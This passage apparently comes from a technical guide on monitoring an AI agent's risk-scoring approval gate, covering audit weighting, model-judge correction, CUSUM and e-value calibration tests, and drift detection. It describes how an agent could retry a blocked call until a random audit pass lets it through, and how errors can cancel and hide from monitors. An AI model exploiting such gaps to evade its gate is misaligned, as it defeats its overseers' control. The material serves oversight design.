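Expert time is scarce, so the operator has to choose which calls to audit. In the running example, every call has the same 4% chance of selection, and most of the 400 audits go to calls that are almost certainly harmless. Auditing high-scoring calls more often finds more harm, but the operator then has to correct for the uneven selection. If a call has probability π of entering the audit, it gets a weight of 1/π. The estimated number of harmful calls is

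Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the audited calls and y is 1 for a harmful call and 0 for a harmless one. This is inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a different gate also handles 10,000 calls a week. Its operator audits 2% of the 9,000 low-scoring calls and 22% of the other 1,000, for a total of 400 audits again.

| Group | Calls | Audited | Harmful calls found | Weight | Estimated harmful calls |
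|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 9,000 | 180 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Others | 1,000 | 220 | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 5 | | 68 |

Without weights, five harmful calls in 400 would suggest a total of 125. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² = √(2,450 + 64) ≈ 50

The one harmful call found in the low-scoring group accounts for almost three-quarters of the estimate and 97% of its variance. If the auditors had missed it, the estimate would have been 18 with a standard error of 8, which would have made the estimate seem much more precise than it was. Finding no harmful calls in 180 is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.7%, or 150 harmful calls in the group. Finding one harmful call is consistent with anywhere from about 1 to 275 in the group. An operator should therefore report an exact binomial interval for the low-scoring group instead of relying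 on the standard error.

Labelling mistakes also matter most among the low-scoring calls. If experts wrongly label one harmless action in 200 as harmful, they will record on average about 0.9 false harms among the 180 low-scoring calls, and weighting turns these into 45. A second expert should check every harmful label in that group and some of the harmless ones, because checking only the harmful labels could only lower the count.

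Uneven sampling is still worthwhile when the score ranks calls well. In the running example, Score A puts only 15 of the 100 harmful calls in the low-scoring 9,000. Auditing 2% of those 9,000 and 22% of the rest would give a standard error of about 32, compared with 49 for auditing 4% of all calls. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the score only divides the cases into groups, and that the estimate is valid because cases are sampled randomly within each group and then weighted.

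*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used such weights in a security survey of 31,132 installable agent skills. Skills with bundled scripts made up 11.5% of the total but 40% of the audit sample, so each received a weight of 0.29. The survey estimated that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable, leaving out the uncertain cases. Counting all of those as vulnerable would have raised the figure to 29.9%. With a 1% rate of harm, a few "unsure" labels could change the estimate far more, so the operator should decide in advance how to count them.

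The operator should draw the audit sample from every call the agent proposes, including blocked calls and calls that allow-rules exempt from the gate. The operator should also log each call's selection probability, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the weights after the scores or audit rates change. Reviewers can still investigate anything suspicious, but a call they chose by hand should enter the weighted estimate only if the random draw also selected it.

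### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can label all 10,000 calls, and a small expert sample can then correct its bias. Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful calls (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of harmless calls unflagged (its specificity). In the running example it flags 278 calls, of which 198 are harmless, so its raw count is almost three times too high. The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, is

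true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1)/0.78, or 1%, which is the true rate. But if the judge's specificity had fallen to 97% without the operator noticing, the judge would flag 377 calls and the corrected rate would be 2.3%. When harm is rare, a one-point error in specificity can more than double the estimate.

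Such slips are likely when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports measurements of the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler shows that a correction borrowed from one model can reverse a comparison between two models. These were exam answers, but judges' accuracy also varies with the agent runs they judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

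In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing one correction for all of them gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. A random expert audit of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. Applied to harm, their estimator is

estimated harmful calls = Σ mᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum covers all calls, and m is the probability of harm implied by the judge's verdict. The second covers only the audited calls and corrects for the judge's errors, giving more weight to the kinds of calls that experts rarely audit. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as calls are selected for audit at random with known probabilities and the experts are right. The operator should estimate each call's m from other labelled calls.

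When harm is rare, how the audits are allocated makes a large difference. The table compares four ways to allocate the same 400 audits in the running example, using the judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Method | Standard error (true total 100) |
|---|---|
| Audit 4% of all calls, no judge | 49 |
| Same audit, with verdicts entered as 0 or 1 | 72 |
| Same audit, with verdicts converted to probabilities | 43 |
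| Converted verdicts, flagged calls audited ten times as often | 27 |

Entering the judge's raw verdicts makes the estimate worse than having no judge, because the judge raises 198 false alarms. Converting them means setting m to 0.29 for a flagged call (80 of 278) and 0.002 for an unflagged one (20 of 9,722). Using the judge to decide which calls experts audit improves the estimate more. Ameur and colleagues derive the best allocation, which makes the audit probability proportional to √(m(1 − m)), with a fixed minimum. In this case, it selects about 32% of flagged calls and 3.2% of the rest. The minimum is needed because a judge can be confidently wrong about a whole type of call, and only audits of unflagged calls would reveal the error.

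Audits of this kind supply the outcomes used in calibration alarms and in recalibrating the score, but they depend on experts being able to judge what a blocked call would have done.

### What to run and what to replay

When experts can't tell what a blocked call would have done, the most direct way to find out is to let a few risky calls run. Feng and colleagues mention a clinical version, in which hospitals would withhold a model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical. Adam and colleagues object that clinicians would stop trusting a model that treated two similar patients differently. A random audit avoids this objection because it doesn't change what the gate does.

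Suppose the operator of the running example lets 5% of the 400 calls scoring 0.10 run without review. Twenty calls would run each week, and two would cause harm on average. The expected loss would be 40 units, compared with 20 for reviewing them. The extra loss is small, but the experiment would yield only twenty outcomes a week, and experts could label the same proposals without running them. The experiment makes sense only if the effects are hard to predict, the damage is small and reversible, and the affected users have agreed. Changes to scratch files or to a test database that staff can restore might qualify.

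Random passes also create a loophole, because an agent can retry a blocked call until it gets through. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an agent that retried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting the call through. The operator can close most of this loophole by making one random draw per task and applying the result to every similar call in that task.

Payments, deletions in production, messages to outsiders and anything that exposes real passwords should run only as a replay, with invented data and dummy credentials. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* takes this approach for all its tasks, including those involving financial actions and privacy leaks. But replaying one call doesn't show what the agent would have done next. To find out, the operator has to run the whole task in the sandbox with and without the gate, as Ray did, and repeat it enough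 times to rule out ordinary variation.

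## Detecting miscalibration from audited outcomes

The simplest way to check a score after launch is to track the ratio of observed to expected harms in each week's audit. In the running example, the scores of the 400 audited calls predict about four harms, so finding eight gives a ratio of 2.

One week's ratio is weak evidence, though. When harms are rare and independent, the standard deviation of their count is roughly the square root of the expected number, so an expected count of four has a standard deviation of two. If eight harms are observed when four were expected, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.86 to 3.9, which includes 1.

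Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever a weekly audit finds eight or more harms. With a calibrated score, that happens in about 5% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Any fixed test will eventually give a false alarm if repeated indefinitely, which Farran (2026) describes in *When Your Model Stops Working* as the basic trap of monitoring. Raising the threshold to 11 harms cuts false alarms to about one every seven years, but if the rate of harm doubled, the alarm would then take 5.4 weeks on average to go off.

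The operator could also pool several weeks of data. The standard error of the ratio is about 0.5 for one week, 0.25 for four weeks and 0.14 for a quarter. But long windows mix old data with new. If the rate doubles halfway through a four-week window, the expected ratio for that window is only 1.5. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* addresses this trade-off for a COVID-19 survival model by updating it on the latest 2,000 patients. In the running example, 2,000 audited calls would take five weeks to collect and contain about 20 harms.

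### Adding up weekly evidence

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids choosing a window by carrying evidence over from week to week. It compares two explanations of the audit results: either the scores are right, or harm is twice as common as they imply. If an audit finds y harms when the scores predict 4, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two is

W = y ln 2 − 4

The chart adds each week's W to a running total and resets the total to zero if it would become negative:

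Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The operator raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, here ln 100, or about 4.6. While the score is calibrated, W averages −1.2. If the true rate of harm doubles, audits find eight harms a week on average, so W averages 8 ln 2 − 4, or about 1.5. S then passes the limit after about three weeks. The table shows one possible run, in which the rate doubles at the start of week 5.

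| Week | Harms found | Observed/expected | W | CUSUM | Sum of W since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.92 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −1.76 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | −1.23 | 0 | −2.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | −2.61 | 0 | −5.60 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −4.75 |
| 6 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 3.09 | −2.51 |
| 7 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 4.64 | −0.97 |

The alarm comes at the end of week 7. With counts this small, the time to detection depends a good deal on luck. The CUSUM would detect a little over half of such doublings within three weeks, but would take more than five weeks to detect nearly one in five. With this limit, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 weeks, and in this example it is probably several hundred.

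Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend the chart to other kinds of error. Their alternative explanation replaces each score p with

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This is the regression behind the calibration intercept and slope, rewritten with δ = e^a and γ = b. An operator can run one chart for scores that are too low overall (δ above 1), another for scores that are too high (δ below 1), and two more for scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The exact weekly evidence for a doubling of the odds is y ln 2 − Σ ln(1 + p), where the sum is over the audited calls. Doubling the odds raises a 30% risk only to 46%, so with Score A the evidence grows by about 1.2 a week instead of 1.5, and detection takes about four weeks.

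Franck and colleagues set the alarm limit by simulation. At each step they draw thousands of sets of outcomes, using the scores as the true probabilities, and set the limit so that a small, fixed share of the simulated totals exceed it. This method suits audits in which the number and mix of calls vary from week to week. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 in 200 per step, their charts ran for 205 to 234 steps on average before a false alarm. When they doubled the odds of an event, a chart that received one outcome at a time signalled after 37 outcomes on average. But they drew the scores evenly from 0 to 1, so about half the cases were events. In the running example, the harm rate is 1%, and three weeks of audits cover 1,200 calls.

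They also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in photographs. They left aircraft and birds out of both training and recalibration, then monitored 8,000 images of the other vehicles and animals, followed by 2,000 of aircraft and birds. The chart gave no signal during the first 8,000 images and signalled after 47 images of aircraft and birds.

The expected count is the sum of the audited calls' scores, so an operator can audit some score bands more heavily than others without adding weights to the chart. This works only if selection for audit depends on the score alone. Suppose the operator audits calls flagged by the model judge from the earlier example ten times as often as other calls, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score. The audit would then find about 26 harmful calls in a week when the scores predicted about seven, even though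 the scores were well calibrated. The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate uniform random sample for the chart.

### Evidence the operator can check at any time

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, however well calibrated the score. An operator who wants a limit on the chance of ever having one can use a sequential test, in which the evidence works like the winnings of a gambler betting against the score. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it each week by

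Eₜ = 2^yₜ · e^(−xₜ)

where x is the sum of the audited calls' scores. This is the same evidence as before, without the logarithm or the reset. If the score is calibrated, a call with score p doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, which multiplies it by 1 + p on average. That is never more than e^p, so the division by e^x means the gambler can't expect to make money.

Statisticians call E an e-value, and the running product Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ a test supermartingale: it is never negative, starts at 1, and has no tendency to grow while the hypothesis is true. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses such products to test forecasts. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality,

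P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

If the score stays calibrated, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often the operator checks. Otherwise, a gambler who started with 1 unit could stop on reaching 100 and profit on average, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. The operator can therefore check after every label, or enlarge the audit because the evidence looks worrying, without weakening the guarantee.

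The guarantee depends on harms being independent once the scores are known. If every mistake produces two harmful calls in the audit, the average weekly multiplier is e², or about 7.4, instead of 1, and the evidence of miscalibration can grow rapidly even though the average score is right. Agents often make several related calls in one task, so the chart should use only one randomly chosen call per task, as CASEL did when setting a threshold. The expected count must also be calculated from those calls alone.

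The other difficulty is the last column of the table. Evidence against the score shrinks by about 1.2 a week on the log scale while the score is calibrated. After a quiet year it would stand near −64, and a doubling would take about 44 weeks to bring it up to 4.6. Farran's solution is to run a separate test from every possible starting time and give each a share of the total stake. The test starting at time t gets a share wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. The combined evidence follows a simple rule:

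Mₜ = Eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

In the running example, if the rate doubled in week 27, the test starting that week would have a share of 1/756 and would need about seven weeks to raise the alarm by itself, instead of three. An operator who keeps a dated log of changes to the agent can often detect a change in the rate sooner by starting a new test at each logged change. If ten such tests are each allowed a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the total chance is at most 1%, and a doubling takes about four and a half weeks to detect.

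Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore shifts that do little damage. The operator can allow for this by testing whether harms exceed, say, 1.25 times the expected number. Each week then adds y ln 1.6 − 3 to the log evidence for a doubling. This averages about 0.76 a week if harms have doubled, so the tolerance doubles the detection delay to six weeks.

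### Audit size and delay

The delay depends heavily on the size of both the audit and the shift. If the scores predict x harms a week and the true number is r times that, a test designed for that shift gains

x(r ln r − r + 1)

a week on average. The table gives the number of weeks this takes to reach ln 100.

| Calls audited per week | Harm halves | Rises by half | Doubles | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
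| 100 | 30 | 43 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Quadrupling the number of audits cuts the detection delay to a quarter. The delay can be much longer if the test is designed for a larger shift than the one that occurs. With 400 audits, a test designed to detect a doubling of harm takes about 29 weeks to detect a 50% rise, and if harm rises by less than 44%, its evidence doesn't grow on average. Designing for too small a shift adds little delay. The same test detects a tripling in 1.1 weeks, compared with 0.9 weeks for a test designed for a tripling. It therefore makes sense to design for the smallest shift worth detecting.

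Faster detection isn't always worth the cost. When the odds of harm doubled in the earlier example, the outdated threshold wasted about 80 units a week. Auditing 1,600 calls a week instead of 400 would detect such a shift about two weeks sooner, saving roughly 180 units each time. If each audit costs at least as much as an ordinary review, the extra audits would cost at least 1,200 units every week. Auditing 400 calls a week is enough to detect large shifts quickly. If a new agent model raised the rate of harm from 1% to 9.8%, the evidence would grow by about 23 a week and reach the limit within two days if the operator checked it as labels arrived.

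### A detector built for hospital models

In 2020, Sharon Davis and colleagues published a detector that monitors the whole calibration curve instead of testing for one chosen shift. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector works and applies it to ten years of surgical records.

The detector starts with a logistic calibration curve, which converts each score into the probability that recent outcomes support. Whenever an outcome arrives, online gradient descent moves the curve slightly towards it. In the simplest version, with only an intercept a, the update is

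a ← a + η(y − c)

where c is the curve's current probability for that case, y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and η sets the size of the step. If c is 0.03, a harmful call raises a by 0.97η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03η. It takes about 32 harmless calls to cancel one harmful call, which is the right balance for a risk of 3%. The published detector adjusts the size of its steps with Adam, a standard method that takes recent gradients into account.

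The detector then measures the gap between each score and the updated curve, and passes the gaps to an algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing). Adwin keeps a window of recent gaps and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would likely produce, it drops the older part. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version, which raises an alarm only when the gaps grow. The remaining window provides the data for updating the model. In simulations, most of the cases in these windows came from after the drift began.

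The surgical study covered 1.57 million operations at VA hospitals between 2014 and 2023. The researchers trained three random forests on 2013 data and updated them whenever the detector raised an alarm.

| Outcome within 30 days | Average rate | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |
| Unplanned readmission | 8.5% | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |

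Calibration stayed stable in the updated models and deteriorated in the originals, so the alarms were useful. Four of the 12 alarms came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery. Nobody knows exactly when the drift in real records began, so the study can't measure detection delay or the false-alarm rate. All three models needed recalibration in their first year, which may partly reflect a poor initial fit. The death model's ratio of observed to expected deaths was already 0.92 on the 2013 test data, although its interval included 1.

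An operator could attach the detector to any gate that produces a score, since only the calibration curve is logistic and the surgical models were random forests. Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression, which seems to be a misreading. Rare harms are a harder problem. The VA recorded about 30 deaths a week, while the audit in the running example found four harms. If every call's odds of harm doubled in that example, the average gap between score and curve would rise from zero to only about 0.008. Expected calibration error has the same weakness when harm is rare, so the operator may need to measure the gaps in log-odds or look only at scores near the threshold.

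Farran points out that Adwin also limits false alarms only within a single window, so it offers no guarantee over years of monitoring. It still did well in Farran's benchmark, which used 10,000 synthetic streams of 5,000 numerical predictions with a change halfway through. Adwin gave false alarms in 0.9% of streams and detected an abrupt change after 27 observations on average. Farran's own method had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, within its guaranteed 5%, but took 77 observations. When the change began in part of the data and spread, Adwin took 115 observations and Farran's method took 1,919. Page-Hinkley, the machine-learning name for a CUSUM, gave false alarms in 99.6% of streams with its software's default settings, so operators should set the limit for their own data.

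Farran's method also tests for any change in calibration rather than for miscalibration itself, so it raises no alarm if a score was wrong from the first day and may raise one if calibration improves. Its benchmark used numerical outcomes, each of which carries far more information than a yes-or-no label for a rare harm.

### Opposite errors in two tools

All of these methods can miss errors that cancel in the total. Suppose the weekly audit should find 2.5 harmful shell commands and 1.5 harmful database queries. Then a new sandbox reduces harmful shell commands to 1 a week, and the end of nightly backups raises harmful queries to 3. The total is still 4, so the overall ratio stays at 1 and the CUSUM is no more likely to raise an alarm than before. But the gate now blocks too many shell commands and allows too many dangerous queries.

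Davis and colleagues saw something similar in the surgical records, where the original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so they dominated the overall result. If the drift had affected only women, an overall monitor could easily have missed it. *Bet on Features* (2026), which develops sequential tests for forecasts, treats overall calibration as the weakest requirement and calibration across every chosen feature as the strongest.

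An operator can keep a separate chart for each tool, but each chart then has less data. In the example, evidence from the database queries grows by about 0.58 a week, so the doubling takes eight weeks to detect. More charts also mean more false alarms. Ten tools, each with an upward and a downward test, require 20 tests. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 20%. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns that small false-alarm rates build up this way across features and over time, until staff tire of the alerts.

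The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests would then need to reach 2,000 instead of 100. Because evidence multiplies, this 20-fold increase lengthens the delay by only 65%, from eight weeks to 13 for the database queries. Splitting the audit into small segments usually adds more delay than the correction does. The documentation for Alibi Detect, a software library for detecting drift, also describes a false-discovery-rate correction, which allows a chosen fraction of alarms, on average, to be false. That may suit a list of tools for someone to investigate, but it is less suitable for an alarm that restricts the agent automatically.

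Score bands are also worth charting separately, especially the band just below the threshold. In the running example, 500 calls a week score 0.03, and a uniform audit selects about 20 of them, among which 0.6 harms are expected. If the odds of harm doubled in that band alone, detecting the change would take about 21 weeks. Auditing 100 of these calls a week would shorten this to about four weeks. To limit the number of tests, the operator could choose a few segments in advance, such as this band and the tools that can do irreversible damage.

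### Late labels and new definitions

If only half of all harms come to light within a week, last week's audited calls should have two confirmed harms, not four. The operator can either wait until the labels are final, which delays every detection by the whole waiting period, or reduce the expected count to match the calls' age. The second approach is faster but works only if harms keep surfacing at the same speed. If a new logging tool revealed three-quarters of them within a week, the confirmed count would rise from two to three without any change in the agent.

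Late outcomes also complicate sequential tests, because calls made in different weeks may share a later cause of harm, such as one outage that turns several earlier deletions into permanent losses. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the evidence from successive forecasts is no longer valid when outcomes arrive more than one step later. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the alarm threshold to e·ln(k)/α for outcomes that arrive k steps later. With weekly steps and α = 0.01, a four-week lag raises the threshold from 100 to about 377. Damping the evidence also restores validity, but it severely reduces the test's power. Expert judgements of the proposed call itself largely avoid the problem, because they don't depend on later events.

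A change in the labelling rule can look like drift. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of heart and metabolic disease that appeared to overestimate risk in the AusDiab population study because the model's developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently from the study. Suppose an operator decides that reading files outside the project now counts as exceeding the user's authority. If one in 200 calls previously labelled harmless is now labelled harmful, a weekly audit will find about six harms instead of four. A test designed to detect a 50% rise in harms would raise an alarm after about 11 weeks, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

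Auditors can check whether a new labelling rule has changed the harm count by applying it to calls they have already labelled. Because the calls are the same, any difference in the number labelled harmful comes from the rule or the people applying it. The operator can then recalibrate the score to the new definition and start a fresh test, instead of continuing one whose earlier evidence used the old definition. Reviewers can also become stricter without any change to the written rule. Auditors can detect this by mixing some old calls into each audit with their original labels hidden. The same check works when a new version of a model judge supplies the labels.

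## Early warnings that need no outcomes

At 400 audits a week, the operator in the running example needs about three weeks of audited outcomes to detect a doubling of harm. The gate's logs are available immediately and cover all 10,000 calls. The logs don't show which calls were harmful, but the operator can use them to check whether the agent's calls or the gate's decisions have changed.

### What to watch

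Block and escalation rates are the easiest early warnings to track. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening model whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment altered the images. The model hadn't changed. If escalations tripled in the running example, the operator would see about 214 a day instead of 71.

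The distribution of scores is worth tracking too, because it can change while the escalation rate stays the same. For example, the scores of many calls might rise from 0.001 to 0.03, just below the threshold.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes patterns of tool use with ten features that don't name any tool, including run length, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data. The paper also tests a simpler method that counts calls to each known tool, but a run that uses only unknown tools then becomes a row of zeros. An operator can add features of the arguments, such as the number of records a call affects or whether it sends data outside the company. Where privacy rules forbid storing users' text, structured descriptions may be enough. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*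 (2026) describes a system that monitors such descriptions in an application with hundreds of millions of users.

The operator can also send some calls to a second reviewer model and track how often the two reviewers disagree. Some disagreement is normal, since even a single reviewer can give different verdicts on the same action, so only a change from the usual rate is informative.

### A simple index

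The population stability index (PSI) summarises how far a distribution has moved. The analyst sorts calls into score bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of old calls in band i and qᵢ is the share of new ones. Identical distributions give 0. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift. The table applies the index to Score A in two different weeks.

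| Score | Calls at launch | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7,000 | 6,809 | 9,200 |
| 0.004 | 2,000 | 1,964 | 600 |
| 0.03 | 500 | 530 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 509 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 188 | 20 |
| Escalated | 500 | 697 | 100 |
| Harmful calls predicted | 100 | 138 | 29 |
| PSI | – | 0.009 | 0.36 |

In week B, the company has moved its agent to writing documentation. If the calls in each band are as risky as before, the scores are still right and harm has fallen, yet the PSI is high enough to count as a large shift. In week A, escalations are up 39%, but the PSI is tiny because few calls are in the top bands. Someone following the rule of thumb would dismiss this change, although with 10,000 independent calls in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.0008.

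Operators can set a better limit by resampling their own data, as long as the resampling copies the real comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show what happens otherwise. They propose an index of how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from approved examples. A language model turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, and the index is

D = 1 − cos(g, p)

where g is the average of the approved vectors, p is the average of recent ones, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. An operator could use vectors of tool calls instead, to measure how far new actions are from the fitting data.

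In a simulation with artificial vectors, g came from 500 approved examples and p from 100. Splitting the 500 examples in half and comparing the halves set the limit too low, because an average of 250 vectors is less noisy than an average of 100. As a result, the index flagged about 90% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%. Resampling one group of 500 and one of 100 fixed the problem.

### A classifier that tells old calls from new

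A classifier two-sample test can check many features together. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the steps, here with numbers for the running example:

1. Take 2,000 calls from the fitting data and label them 0. Take 2,000 recent calls and label them 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the first half to predict the label from features such as the tool, the target and the score.
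4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
5. Compare the result with 50%, the accuracy to expect if nothing has changed.

According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), when two groups are alike, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart on n test cases roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 2,000 test calls, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. Without any shift, the accuracy would exceed 51.8% about 5% of the time and 53% about 0.4% of the time.

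The formula assumes independent calls. If calls from one task end up in both halves, the classifier can learn the name of that week's project and score above 50% even though nothing important has changed. The operator can avoid this by taking one call per task and removing dates and identifiers.

The test is also poor at detecting rare changes. If 1% of recent calls were of an entirely new kind, even a perfect classifier would reach only 50.5% accuracy, and the operator would need about 62,000 test calls for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new kind of call used a new tool, checking calls against a list of known tool names would flag the first such call.

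### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring without outcome labels on 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards between 2010 and 2020. A neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the network's outputs for two groups of patients using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the groups have the same distribution and grows as outputs become more alike within each group than across groups. The researchers chose to apply this measure to the network's outputs because that combination did best on artificial shifts.

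| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Patients' sex | No |
| Community-hospital model used in academic hospitals | Yes |
| Academic-hospital model used in community hospitals | No |
| Change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests | Yes |
| More sensitive version of another blood test | No |
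| COVID-19 pandemic, all months together | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The detected shifts came with worse ranking, at least for some patients. For example, the c statistic for respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood-test ordering. The pandemic results show that pooling several months of data can hide a short, sharp change.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated refitting the network whenever the detector raised an alarm, which worked better than refitting at fixed intervals. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, 1,000 hospital stays per test and the latest 60 days of data for refitting.

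The paper reports that, during the pandemic, updating raised the c statistic by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe because the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The paper gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for several diagnostic groups in test data from 2019 and 2020. Updating probably helped, but by much less.

The study is also a limited guide to risk scores because it measured ranking, not calibration. The researchers gave deaths extra weight in training, which tends to push predicted risks above the true rates. Only detection worked without labels, since refitting the network required records of who had died.

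### From a shift to a loss of performance

Some newer monitors are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. Each depends on an assumption that the operator can't check without outcomes.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of cases with a high predicted error grows. The method assumes that cases wrongly flagged as error-prone don't become more common after deployment. In tests with artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from other states and years, it detected only 48%, with 2% false alarms. The second model would be hard to train for a gate, because an audit that finds four harmful calls a week provides few examples of serious errors.

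Other monitors use disagreement between models. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced one that can work with as few as ten new cases. The monitor trains a critic to disagree with the deployed model on new cases, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains. If the critic can disagree much more often than it could on familiar data, the training data probably wasn't enough to determine the right answers for the new cases.

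*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does not require training a critic after deployment. It samples many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with held-out familiar data. The monitor raised few alarms when a hospital mortality model trained on data from before 2018 was applied to later patients, for whom the model still worked well. It raised alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups and performed worse. With batches of 10 to 50 cases, it detected 89% to 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images, but only 25% to 69% in heart-disease records, where results varied widely between runs.

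The theory behind it assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, and that the shift changes no event's probability by more than κ. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement implies a loss of accuracy if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate. But the disagreement rate is itself a probability, so it can't rise by more than κ, and the condition can never hold. Therefore, only the experiments support treating disagreement as a sign of lost accuracy.

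*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the betting tests used for audited outcomes. A standard conformal test martingale ranks each new case by how strange it is compared with earlier ones and bets that the ranks won't be uniform. The weighted version first reweights the old cases to match the new mix, so a mild change in the mix shouldn't make the bet win. On medical-spending data, the standard version raised an alarm after a harmless shift, but the weighted version didn't. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time after that shift.

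However, the weighted test measures strangeness by prediction error, so it needs outcomes. *WATCH* also includes a label-free companion test, which uses only the inputs and detects only a change in the mix of inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that standard conformal martingales behave much the same under slow drift whether it is harmful or harmless. The evidence these martingales accumulate can even shrink once the new data become the norm.

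Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem by adding the assumption that each new case doesn't depend on the order of earlier ones. Calls within one agent task would often violate this, which is another reason to test only one call per task.

Some monitors fill in missing outcomes with the deployed model's own predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that, without any real labels, these monitors' false-alarm guarantees require assumptions about the model's calibration. Relying on those guarantees to test whether an action-risk score is calibrated is therefore circular.

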